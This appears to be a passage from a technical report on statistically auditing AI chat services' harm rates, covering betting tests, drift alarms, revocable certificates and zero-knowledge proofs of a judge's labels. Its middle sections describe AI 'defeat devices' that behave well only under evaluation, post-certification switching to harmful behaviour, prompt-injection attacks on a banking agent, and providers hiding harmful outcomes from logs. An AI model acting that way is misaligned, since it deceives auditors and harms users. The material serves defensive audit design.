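This flexibility requires more labels. The table shows how many consecutive harmless entries each method needs for a 0.5% cap. The confidence sequence is the one Usama and Qadir use, which initially gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%.

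| Method | Harmless entries in a row needed | Looks allowed | If one entry is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, no harm allowed | 598 | One | The system fails |
| Stake all the money each time | 598 | Any number | The system can never pass |
| Usama and Qadir's ten bets | about 690 | Any number | The test continues |
| Bet on a rate of 0.2% | 996 | Any number | About 304 more harmless entries |
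| Confidence sequence | 2,127 | Any number | The test continues |

In Usama and Qadir's simulation of a system whose harm rate was half the 2% limit, the ten bets needed a median of 1,070 entries and the confidence sequence needed 2,340. An auditor who knows the limit in advance should use the bets and keep the confidence sequence for reporting the harm rate.

### Drawing from a closed log

So far, we have assumed that each entry is a fresh draw from a system with a fixed harm rate. But once October is over and the provider has committed to the log, the number of harmful entries in it is fixed, and only the order in which the auditor draws entries is random. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method uses this fact and assumes nothing about how the entries came about, so its guarantee holds even if harm came in bursts or the provider changed its model mid-month.

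Each label also changes how many harmful replies the remaining entries must contain for there to be a breach. With 100,000 risky entries and a cap of 0.5%, a breach means at least 501 harmful replies. Suppose the auditor has labelled 20,000 entries and found 60 harmful ones. A breach would then require at least 441 harmful replies among the other 80,000, a rate of 0.551%. The auditor therefore sets the odds for the next bet at 0.551% instead of 0.5%, so each further harmless reply is slightly stronger evidence against a breach. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes this replacement as a general way to adapt confidence sequences to draws from a finite list.

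Risk-limiting election audits work the same way. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains ALPHA, a widely used test. After each ballot, the auditors calculate what the average of the remaining ballots would be if the reported winner had not won. They also guess what that average actually is, for example from the reported totals, and bet on the difference. An accurate guess reduces the number of ballots they must inspect, but the limit on wrong approvals holds even if the guess is inaccurate. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the officials count every ballot.

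Elections are easier to audit than harm rates because the question is usually whether a share is above one half. In an example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and 61 draws are enough to conclude that green is the majority. Deciding whether a harm rate is 0.2% or 0.5% takes thousands of draws because harmful replies are rare.

Treating the log as finite reduces the number of labels an auditor needs, but the saving is large only when the auditor labels much of the log. For the strict system, 2,600 entries are only 2.6% of October's risky requests, so the saving is negligible. For the two-thirds mixture, if the log contains 467 harmful replies, an auditor who bets on that number will need roughly 65,000 labels on average to rule out 501. That is still most of the log, but it is possible, whereas 260,000 fresh entries would take more than two and a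 half months to arrive. The certificate from the closed log covers what happened in October, while the one from fresh entries covers the system's underlying rate.

A log that is still growing needs a combination of the two approaches. After each day's root is published, the auditor can draw a fixed share of that day's risky entries and continue the bet. If the share varied from day to day, quiet days would count for too much. Each day's score applies to the average up to that day.

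### The average so far and the current rate

A system's average harm rate can stay under the cap long after its current rate has risen above it. Suppose the cap is 0.5%, and a service handles 900,000 risky requests with a harm rate of 0.3% and then 100,000 with a rate of 1.5%. It has produced 2,700 + 1,500 = 4,200 harmful replies to a million requests, an average of 0.42%. A certificate that the average is under the cap would be true, even though the current rate is three times the cap.

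At the example service's 100,000 risky requests a month, this means nine good months and one bad one. The average would not reach 0.5% until the service had handled 180,000 requests at the higher rate, nearly two months after the change. In that time it would have produced 2,700 harmful replies, while the cap would allow 900.

Podkopaev and Ramdas call the average so far the running risk, and they allow the underlying rate to drift in any way. They warn that their betting bounds assume a constant rate, so they use a different type of bound when the rate may drift. Betting bounds can fail under drift because the stakes are adjusted along the way. If a service causes all its harm at weekends, software that learns from past results could stake a lot on weekdays and nothing at weekends. The software's money would grow steadily even if the service's average was over the cap.

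An auditor can avoid this by keeping the same expected rate *p*, or the same set of rates, throughout. For a given average, swings in the harm rate can only slow the expected growth of a constant bet, so the probability that the money reaches 20 while the average is over the cap is still at most 5%. But the certificate then applies only to the period up to the day the money reaches 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their software never to withdraw a certificate, and in a test one remained in place through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct if the claim is about a rate that never changes. For a real service, every certificate should name the last log entry it covers, not least because a provider may become less careful once certified.

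### Windows and alarms

To assess the current rate, the auditor has to set aside old entries. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that labels a random sample from the most recent window of traffic and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in that window. If the bound is above the limit, the system stops answering or hands over to a person, and it may also return to an earlier version or retrain. The guarantee holds only if the sample is drawn uniformly at random from the window, or from groups defined in advance. In tests on tissue images and other data that changed over time, the system spent almost no time over its limit without having triggered the fallback.

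Shorter windows reveal a change sooner but need far more labels in total, because the sample required for each window barely shrinks with its length. Certifying a month of 100,000 risky requests takes about 600 harmless entries in a row, while certifying a single day of 3,300 takes about 530. Certifying every day of October separately would therefore take more than 16,000 labels.

Each window also brings another chance of error. If a provider sits exactly at its cap and the auditor issues monthly certificates at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year is about 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the auditor can allow a twelfth of that each month, which raises the number of harmless entries required each month from 598 to 1,094. If the series has no planned end, the auditor can set the allowance for month *t* at 5% × 6/(π²*t*²), a schedule that Usama and Qadir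 apply to a series of model updates. These allowances add up to 5% over an unlimited number of months. The twelfth month would then require 1,689 harmless entries.

An alarm reacts faster than a new certificate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard way to turn a sequential test into an alarm by starting a new test at every entry and sounding the alarm when any test reaches its threshold. If each test has a false-alarm probability of *δ*, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/*δ* entries. With *δ* = 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 entries, so an alarm needs a much higher threshold than a certificate.

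Suppose the auditor accepts one false alarm per million labelled entries. An alarm tuned to that rate would detect a jump to 1.5% within about 2,200 labelled entries on average. That is about 16 hours of traffic if a judge labels every risky reply, or about a week if it labels one in ten. A smaller rise, to 0.6%, would take about 147,000 labelled entries to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern for its own method, with longer expected delays for smaller increases in risk.

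*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses similar measures to compare monitors that check a single conversation as it unfolds, including two versions of a betting test. It scores them on the share of safe conversations they flag and on how much of an unsafe conversation passes before they flag it.

### Several caps at once

A declaration may contain an overall cap, a ceiling for each version and a separate cap for minors. If the auditor issues a single certificate covering all of them, and only after every test has reached 20, the auditor does not need to divide the 5% among the tests. The certificate is false only if the provider has broken at least one cap, and the test for that cap has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* uses this rule for ballots that cover several contests, where the audit approves the reported winners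 once every test has passed the threshold at some point.

The auditor does have to divide the 5% error probability when one success among several attempts is enough. Usama and Qadir train four candidate updates and promote the best, so they allow each candidate a quarter of the error probability. This raises the threshold from 20 to 80, which takes 46% more entries on average. They also considered four tolerances without choosing one in advance, so for some tests they divided by 16, which takes 93% more entries than not dividing. If a provider may choose its cap after seeing the data, the auditor should apply the same correction.

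A joint certificate is harder for a good provider to earn, since one unlucky test can delay it. Small groups usually cause the longest delays. If minors send a tenth of the risky requests, a random sample needs about 26,000 entries to include 2,600 of theirs. The auditor should therefore sample small groups separately.

### Entries that depend on one another

Harmful replies often come in clusters, for example when a new jailbreak spreads or one user sends the same request 50 times. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the betting test doesn't require entries to be independent. For a harm cap, it requires only that, if the claim is false, the chance of harm in the next entry is at least the cap, whatever the earlier entries were.

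They give an extreme example of what happens when this condition fails. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a system will succeed on every task or fail on every task. Before the toss, each task has a 50% chance of success. An auditor tests whether the success rate is above 50% by betting half the current money on each task. If the system succeeds on every task, the money grows by half each time and passes 20 after eight tasks. The auditor therefore issues a certificate with probability 50% instead of 5%.

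A careless choice of unit can produce the same error in an audit. Suppose each conversation contains ten risky requests, and in 0.5% of conversations every reply is harmful while in the rest none is. The harm rate is then exactly at the cap. If the auditor draws 100 conversations at random and labels all 1,000 replies, there is a 61% chance that all of them are harmless. In that case, an auditor who bets on 0.2% and treats the replies as 1,000 separate draws, rather than 100 draws of ten replies each, will certify, because 996 harmless entries are enough.

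To handle clustering, the auditor can draw single replies at random from the whole log or place one bet per conversation. With single draws from a closed log, clustering is not a problem because the auditor's random draw determines the chance of picking a harmful entry. The judge can still read the rest of the conversation to understand the reply.

### Labels that arrive late

Careful labelling takes time, but the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows labels to arrive late and in batches. The auditor updates the evidence whenever a batch is complete. Late labels postpone the certificate but don't affect its error probability, provided that the delay is independent of the label.

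Harmful replies probably take longer to label, because labellers disagree about them or send them to a specialist. Suppose a system is exactly at the cap and the auditor has drawn 1,001 entries, of which five are harmful and still under review. If the auditor counts only the finished labels, the 996 harmless replies bring the auditor's money to 20 units and the system passes. With the five harmful replies included, the auditor would have about 0.2 units left.

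The auditor should therefore process labels in the order the entries were drawn and wait at the first missing one. If that takes too long, the auditor can provisionally count unlabeled entries as harmful. When harm shows up only months later, the auditor needs other evidence in the meantime. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring indirect signals, and notes that researchers had not yet applied anytime-valid methods to assessing governance evidence.

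### Experiments on deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas built an alarm for ordinary classifiers. It goes off when a lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on the error rate in testing by more than a chosen tolerance. It works with any measure of error that has a fixed minimum and maximum. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10 percentage points and then fed it distorted digits in batches of 50. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, though it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. Clean digits didn't set it off. The method thus distinguished changes that hurt the classifier from changes in appearance alone.

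Their tolerances are far too wide for a harm cap. In one simulation, a test set of 1,000 examples left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original error rate, five times the October cap. An auditor can avoid this problem by using their method to compare the service with a fixed cap instead of an earlier measurement.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a language model still behaves like the version that passed its evaluation. The auditor sends the same prompts to both versions, and a classifier scores each reply, for example for toxicity. A small neural network is trained on earlier batches to detect how the two sets of scores differ, and its output determines a bet on the next batch. If the versions behave alike, the bets can't make money on average. The auditor reports a change when the money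 reaches 20 times the starting amount.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models, making ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered copies within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. The auditor can also set a tolerance to ignore small changes. With a strict tolerance, the test detected all five models that had been trained further on apparently unrelated tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. All five had become more toxic, one of them more so than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

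A detected change means that old measurements of a version's harm rate no longer apply. It doesn't show that the version has breached a cap, since the test also detects improvements. To run the test, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the original version and a classifier for the behaviour in question. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

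Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use betting tests to control a system rather than to audit it. Their example is a hospital whose medical assistant is retrained every week. The contract for the assistant allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The system gives each answer a confidence score. For each of 15 thresholds, it runs a separate bet against the claim that answers scoring above the threshold fail too often. It releases only answers that score above the lowest threshold whose bet has succeeded, and withholds all answers until a bet succeeds.

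Tests of the method covered 480 simulated streams of questions from eight specialist benchmarks, 160 streams with deliberately difficult shifts, and 10,300 rounds in which models were retrained during use. Of the ten methods compared directly, only this one stayed within the limit throughout and still released answers in every setting.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds 5% plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. This is weaker than a certificate that the rate is under 5%. The guarantee also assumes that less confident answers fail more often and that the safe threshold moves only slowly. The method needs an automatic verdict on every answer, but few kinds of harm in open conversation can be judged automatically.

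Their formula for the time to certify also shows why methods designed for a 5% limit may work poorly for a 0.5% limit. It bounds the average number of answers needed at 4(ln(1/*δ*) + 1)/*η*², where *δ* is the error probability and *η* is the gap between the limit and the true rate. For the strict system, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points and *δ* = 5%, the bound is nearly 1.8 million answers. The likelihood-ratio test needs about 2,600 because its stakes are set to account for nearly every answer being harmless.

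## When behaviour changes after a certificate is issued

A certificate for October covers only October, but customers and regulators will rely on it in November. By then the provider may have replaced a model version, or stopped behaving well once it passed. Even a correct certificate can therefore be weak evidence about the service people are now using.

### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

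Every vehicle sold in the US needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB. A car earns the certificate by running on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected this test and fully turned on the emission controls only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law prohibits such software, known legally as a defeat device.

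In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed engine software for defeat devices, which have one part that checks for an emissions test and another that changes how the engine runs. Volkswagen's software assumed at the start of a drive that a test might be under way. It switched to dirtier settings once the distance covered over time no longer fitted any of its stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. A Fiat model used only a timer, and cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often from about 27 minutes after the engine started. The detection can be crude, because mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only keeps emissions low for longer. The researchers found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 software versions they examined, which spanned eight years.

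In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) says that an AI system has a defeat device if something in its input distinguishes evaluation from real use, its behaviour secretly depends on that difference, and it scores better under evaluation as a result. Ferrara argues that a model can acquire such behaviour in training without anybody intending it, so even an honest provider's system may have a defeat device.

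Researchers from West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. An auditor who samples real traffic has the same advantage, since there is no separate test for the system to recognise. But a provider can still cheat by waiting until the auditor announces the certificate and then changing how the system behaves.

### How much harm can follow

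In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm this strategy allows. The adversary is anyone who can make the system more harmful at will, such as an attacker who plants instructions in the text an AI agent reads, or a provider that can swap the system's strict version for its lenient one.

The result requires that the adversary can see when the auditor certifies the system, that the certificate is permanent, and that nobody inspects the system afterwards. The adversary must also be able to leave the system completely alone during the assessment and keep its access afterwards. The formula uses four quantities:

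- *H* is the number of requests the system handles after certification;
- *v* is the chance of harm per request when the adversary is active;
- *p* is the chance of harm per request when the adversary is inactive;
- *g* is the highest acceptable chance that a clean system fails to get a certificate.

On average, the adversary can cause at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *g*)

more harmful events than a clean system would. The proof is short:

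1. The adversary stays inactive until the auditor certifies the system. Everything the auditor sees has the same probabilities as for a clean system, so the chance of a certificate is also the same, at least 1 − *g*.
2. The adversary then becomes active. Each request now leads to harm with probability *v* instead of *p*, which adds *H*(*v* − *p*) harmful events on average over *H* requests.
3. Without a certificate the adversary adds nothing, so the average gain is *H*(*v* − *p*) multiplied by the chance of a certificate.

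Suppose the provider uses only the strict version in October, with a harm rate of 0.2%, and only the lenient version in November, with a harm rate of 1%. With 100,000 risky requests in November and *g* = 5%, the formula gives 100,000 × 0.008 × 0.95 = 760 extra harmful replies. A provider that gets the certificate would produce about 1,000 harmful replies in November, twice the cap, even though its October certificate would still be true.

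Early certification makes this worse. With the betting test described above, an auditor who labels every risky reply could certify the strict version on the first day of October. If inspection then stops, the provider can switch versions for the rest of October as well.

### Why a stricter test doesn't help

An auditor might respond by cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.5%. The betting test would then need an average of about 4,500 labelled entries to certify the strict version, instead of 2,600. There would still be 760 extra harmful replies, provided clean systems passed as often as before. A stricter test certifies fewer systems that are harmful during the assessment, but this adversary's system is harmless then.

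The test affects the formula only through *g*, and raising *g* means turning away more good providers. An auditor who certified nobody would prevent all harm after certification, but certification would be useless.

None of this contradicts the test's guarantee, which limits the chance of certifying a system that is over the cap while the auditor is watching.

### Experiments with robots and a banking agent

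Singh tried the strategy in RoCo, a simulation in which language models plan the movements of several robots. A plan counted as a violation if it brought the robots closer together than a set distance. The attack suppressed collision warnings only after the certificate was issued. In the most successful run, 34 of the next 36 usable episodes contained violations. Two other runs had violations in 23 of 30 episodes and 14 of 31. Three clean episodes were enough to get the certificate, because it ruled out only violation rates of 88% or more.

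A second experiment, with a proper control group, tested a banking agent in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents. All 48 runs earned a certificate. Singh then continued each run twice with the same four tasks, once with malicious instructions planted in the agent's data and once without. The agent committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with the planted instructions and in none of 191 without them, where one more task timed out. If the timeout counts as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29. The formula gives two when *v* = 50%, *p* = 0 and the certificate is certain to be issued, so the experiment mainly confirms that the attack still works after certification.

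Keeping the certificate secret may not prevent behaviour from changing after certification. In a third experiment, a language model controlled the attack without knowing when certification happened. Before each task it received a signal that read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% before certification and 74% after. It caused 2.07 violations per eight-task deployment, compared with 1.41 when the signal was a coin toss. This difference is less certain than the others because it could be due to chance if all the missing outcomes counted against it. A provider under audit knows when certification happens because it receives the certificate.

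### A certificate that the auditor can revoke

The auditor can limit the harm by continuing to watch and revoking the certificate if the evidence turns bad. Singh's monitor bets against the claim that the harm rate is at or below a reference rate *p*₀, which here would be the cap. Nobody knows in advance how harmful the system might become, so the monitor divides its starting money equally among *H* possible bad rates. These are evenly spaced between *p*₀ and 100%:

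*rⱼ* = *p*₀ + *j*(1 − *p*₀)/(*H* + 1), for *j* = 1 to *H*.

After *t* labelled replies, *k* of them harmful, the monitor's money is the average of *H* likelihood ratios:

*M* = (1/*H*) Σⱼ (*rⱼ*/*p*₀)ᵏ ((1 − *rⱼ*)/(1 − *p*₀))ᵗ⁻ᵏ.

The auditor revokes the certificate and the system stops permanently when *M* reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for *α* = 5%. By Ville's inequality, a system whose chance of harm never exceeds *p*₀ then has at most a 5% chance of losing its certificate during the *H* requests.

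For *H* of at least 8, the number of harmful events can exceed *p*₀ times the number of requests handled by at most

√(½*H*(ln(*H*/*α*) + *ε*)) + 1, where *ε* = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀).

This bound holds whatever the adversary does, even if it knows the rule and can see *M*. Because *M* is an average of *H* terms, every term must be below *H*/*α* while *M* is below 1/*α*. If harm had run far above *p*₀, the term for the rate closest to the observed one would already have passed *H*/*α*. The bound grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so four times as many requests allow about twice the excess, compared with four times the excess without monitoring.

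The formula is very loose for low caps because *ε* is then large. For a 0.5% cap and 100,000 requests, its limit is nearly 1,800 harmful replies above the permitted 500. Calculating *M* directly gives a much tighter limit. The alarm goes off by the 606th harmful reply, so the excess is at most 106.

A monitor that bets on only one bad rate has no such limit. Suppose the cap is 0.5% and the monitor bets on a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 0.6%, the monitor loses money on average and has only about a 21% chance of ever raising an alarm. The provider could exceed the cap by about 100 harmful replies every month indefinitely.

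Singh's monitor has a weakness: it lets early good behaviour offset later harm. If the provider used the strict version for the first half of November and the lenient one for the second, the system would produce about 600 harmful replies and might well avoid an alarm. The alarm described earlier doesn't have this weakness, because it starts a new test at every entry.

### The cost of stopping

The fall from 12.00 to 3.81 violations per deployment mentioned earlier came from a live test of this monitor. A language model directed the attack on the banking agent, with access to the monitor's rule and the current value of *M*. A monitor that bet on one rate cut violations only to 4.71, and neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without attacks.

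Monitoring left more work unfinished, as the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Without monitoring, the agent committed one violation every two tasks, and at that rate 12.21 tasks would have produced 6.1 violations. Most of the drop in violations therefore came from carrying out fewer tasks. The rest came from the attacker being more cautious and attacking in 68% of the tasks instead of 99%.

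The limit on excess harm applies only if revocation stops the system. An auditor can withdraw a certificate but usually can't switch off the service, so the declaration should specify what the provider must do if the certificate is withdrawn. In the example, the provider could send all conversations to the strict version. Refusals of harmless requests would then rise from 8.7% to 12%, but the service would stay available.

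### Withholding approval until the evidence is in

Singh's monitor lets a system run until there is enough evidence of harm. The monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage*, by Behera and Payal, is fail-closed, meaning it withholds approval until there is enough evidence of safety.

Behaviour can change without an adversary, as in the paper's hospital example. A new rule gives on-call clinicians temporary access to export records, and the audit finds no violations. In one version, the access expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program keeps renewing some of the access, and a later routing change sends more records from a rare group through the sessions that still have it. The audit record is identical in both versions because the audit ended before they diverged.

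The monitor therefore collects fresh outcomes after the provider has settled on the update. For each group of people on a list fixed in advance, it calculates a range of plausible harm rates. With *n* outcomes for the group, *G* groups and a total error probability *α*, the range is the observed rate plus or minus

√(ln(2*Gn*(*n* + 1)/*α*)/(2*n*)).

The monitor then compares each group's range with the threshold, using the three-way rule described earlier. Every group has to pass for the update to be approved, and one clearly harmful group holds it back. A group with no data can't pass. If the declared way of collecting outcomes is biased, or the population has changed, the monitor returns "unsupported".

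The guarantee assumes that outcomes within a group are independent and have a constant harm rate, and that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. The monitor can't detect undeclared violations of these assumptions. A provider that switches versions after approval breaks the constant-rate assumption, so approval has to remain revocable here too.

The monitor's caution also delays approval of safe updates. With a 15% threshold, it had approved none of 272 simulated safe updates after 1,000 attempted observations, 62.5% after 2,500 and all after 5,000. For a 0.5% cap, two groups and a true rate of 0.2%, the formula would require about 1.85 million labelled outcomes from each group. An auditor could keep the decision rule but replace the range with a tighter one that is still valid at any time. In Behera and Payal's comparison, a tighter range gave reliable answers in nine of 18 settings instead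 of four.

### Expiry dates and slow alarms

An expiry date reduces *H*. If the October certificate lapsed after a week instead of a month, the 760 extra harmful replies would fall to about 170. But the provider could behave well during the next assessment and switch again after it. Each renewal should therefore cover all traffic since the last one. The provider could still misbehave in November, but it would probably fail the November audit.

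Vehicle regulators have also moved towards continued checks. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA said it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance programme. New EU emission rules apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex. The definitions on EU Monitor include an on-board system that detects excess emissions and can report them outside the vehicle.

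Continuous monitoring still takes time to detect a change. Suppose the provider switches entirely to the lenient version on the day it gets its certificate. With a 0.5% cap, Singh's monitor would need roughly 4,200 labelled replies on average to raise an alarm. If the auditor labels every risky reply, the alarm comes after about 1.3 days, and the switch causes about 34 extra harmful replies by then. If the auditor labels one in ten, the alarm comes after 13 days and about 340 extra harmful replies. Each day of delay in labelling or in stopping the service adds about 26 more.

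A short deployment may end before there is enough evidence for an alarm. When Singh replayed recorded attacks that lasted four tasks, the monitor raised no alarm in 23 of 48. In 50 eight-task recordings from the experiment with the noisy signal, it raised none in 36 and would have reduced the average number of violations only from 1.72 to 1.58.

Revocation also can't undo harm. Thirty-four insulting replies may be an acceptable price for detecting a switch, but a single catastrophic reply is not.

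### When the provider controls the outcome records

Singh's results assume that the outcome records are truthful. A provider that writes its own log could switch versions and leave out the evidence. If it steadily omitted half of November's 1,000 harmful replies, the monitor would very probably not raise an alarm. Continued monitoring therefore needs the same independent gateway, unannounced requests and independent labels as the original certificate.

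The auditor also needs a rule for missing outcomes. In Singh's assessments, a task without a usable outcome used one of the allotted attempts but didn't count for or against the system. An adversary that could make harmful tasks crash or time out would benefit from that rule. An auditor who expects an adversarial provider should count such outcomes as harmful, just like log entries that the provider can't open, even though an honest provider with unreliable software may then lose its certificate.

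## Checking a cap without reading private conversations

Most of the checks described so far require somebody outside the provider to read conversations. The auditor's labellers read 2,000 for the October sample alone. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations. The provider also wants to keep its model weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the judge secret from the provider. With the right cryptography, the provider can do the counting itself and prove that it counted correctly, but the auditor then relies on a total it can't recompute.

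### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while hiding the data that make it true. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting the verifier to accept.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

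For example, suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

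Proofs about computer programs also rely on random questions that a cheating prover will almost certainly fail. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages replaces the verifier's questions, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. Solberg (2026) calculates that *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model computed, has a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which the auditor can treat as zero.

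### The statement for a harm cap

For October, the public data are the log's root, the number *n* of risky entries, the cap *c* and a commitment to the judge *J*, covering its weights, instructions and flagging threshold. The texts of the entries are secret. The provider proves that it knows entries *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ such that

1. they are all the risky entries under the published root;
2. the committed judge gives each entry its label *yᵢ* = *J*(*eᵢ*), which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless;
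3. *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ ≤ *c* × *n*.

With 100,000 risky entries and a cap of 0.5%, the labels must add up to at most 500.

The third condition is right only if the judge makes no mistakes. With the earlier judge's sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, a system exactly at the cap would get 1,445 flags on average. The limit therefore has to be near that number, less a margin for uncertainty.

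The auditor still needs people to measure the judge's error rates. In prediction-powered inference, for example, the proof could supply the judge's total for all 100,000 conversations, but people would still have to read and label a random sample of 2,000. They could work with names removed and under a duty of confidentiality. Limiting the sample to users who consent would bias it, because people who ask for harmful things will rarely agree.

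To compute the labels, the provider also needs the judge. The auditor can publish the commitment to the judge before October and hand over the judge itself only after the provider has committed to the log. This prevents the provider from training its October models to evade that judge. The provider could still train its November models to evade it, so the auditor needs a new judge every month.

### What the proof has to compute

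The proof has to cover four jobs:

1. It recomputes the hash of each entry and links it to the root. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds per step for BLAKE3, a hash function that takes in 64 bytes at a time. For 10 million exchanges of 4 kilobytes, this comes to about half an hour, not counting the cost of committing to the intermediate results, which Solberg has not measured.
2. It runs the declared risk filter on all 10 million requests. If the provider ran the filter unchecked, it could mark requests with harmful replies as harmless.
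3. It runs the judge on each of the 100,000 risky exchanges.
4. It adds up the labels and compares the total with the limit, which costs almost nothing.

If the judge is a language model, running it takes more computation than any other part of the check. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would take a month.

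Such proofs have since come to require much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced a response. Anthropic open-sourced it in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token, at 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each proof checks a single output token, which is too little for a chat reply but enough for a judge model that labels an exchange "harmful" or "harmless".

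Sable proves every token of a reply. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. The table applies both systems' speeds to the example service, but it doesn't show which system is faster, because the models, chips and text lengths differ.

| Exchanges to judge | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens each | Sable, 4,096 tokens each |
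|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the October sample) | 5 GPU-hours | 51 GPU-hours |
| 100,000 (all risky requests) | 256 GPU-hours | 2,570 GPU-hours |
| 10 million (all requests) | 25,600 GPU-hours | 257,000 GPU-hours |

Proving the judge's work on all of October's risky requests is therefore practical, since it would take one GPU about 11 days at FlashProve's speed. Running a language model as the risk filter on all 10 million requests would take about 35 GPUs all month, so the auditor should either use a much smaller filter or check it on a sample.

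A smaller model saves money only if the proving software is fast. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on 32 processor threads. Proofs can also take up a lot of storage. At 134.8 mebibytes each, 100,000 Sable proofs would fill about 14 terabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) reduces the proof for each component of a layer to less than 4 kilobytes, but its proving time grows with the model's width.

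Neither of the two fast systems is ready for this kind of audit. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights. An audit of October would need 100,000. Proofs made in a batch also expose the prompts. FlashProve hides the weights, but it is meant for users checking answers to their own prompts, so an audit would probably need a version that also hides the conversation.

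Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The difference is a drawback for proving which model wrote a reply, because the provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its users. It hardly matters for a judge, because the auditor can use the whole-number version as the judge and measure its error rates directly.

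### Cheaper checks of part of the computation

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes keeping the service's ordinary arithmetic and proving only random pieces of the computation, chosen after the provider has committed to all of it. The chance of exposing bad computation follows the same formula as for the auditor's unannounced requests, with pieces in place of requests. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6.

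Such a tolerance makes sense against a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money, since nearly all of the computation would then be incorrect. It is unsuitable for protecting a judge, because a provider might need to falsify only a few steps near the end to change "harmful" to "harmless". Song explicitly leaves small tampering with outputs out of scope.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents an even faster method. It commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens selected paths through the network. An older full proof of the same model took 388 seconds. But if the verifier has only a commitment to the model, each proof must include the weights along its path, so the method doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret.

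If the judge makes mistakes, proving its work on only the 2,000 sampled entries doesn't settle the October claim, though it takes little computation. In that sample, the judge described above would flag about 29 replies from a system at the cap and about 24 from one with a harm rate of 0.2%, and chance alone moves the count by about five. Over the whole log, the expected counts are 1,445 and 1,178, which the auditor can easily tell apart if the judge's error rates are known precisely. The auditor therefore needs a total for the whole log, preferably without a proof for every entry.

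### OATH: an audit through the provider's clients

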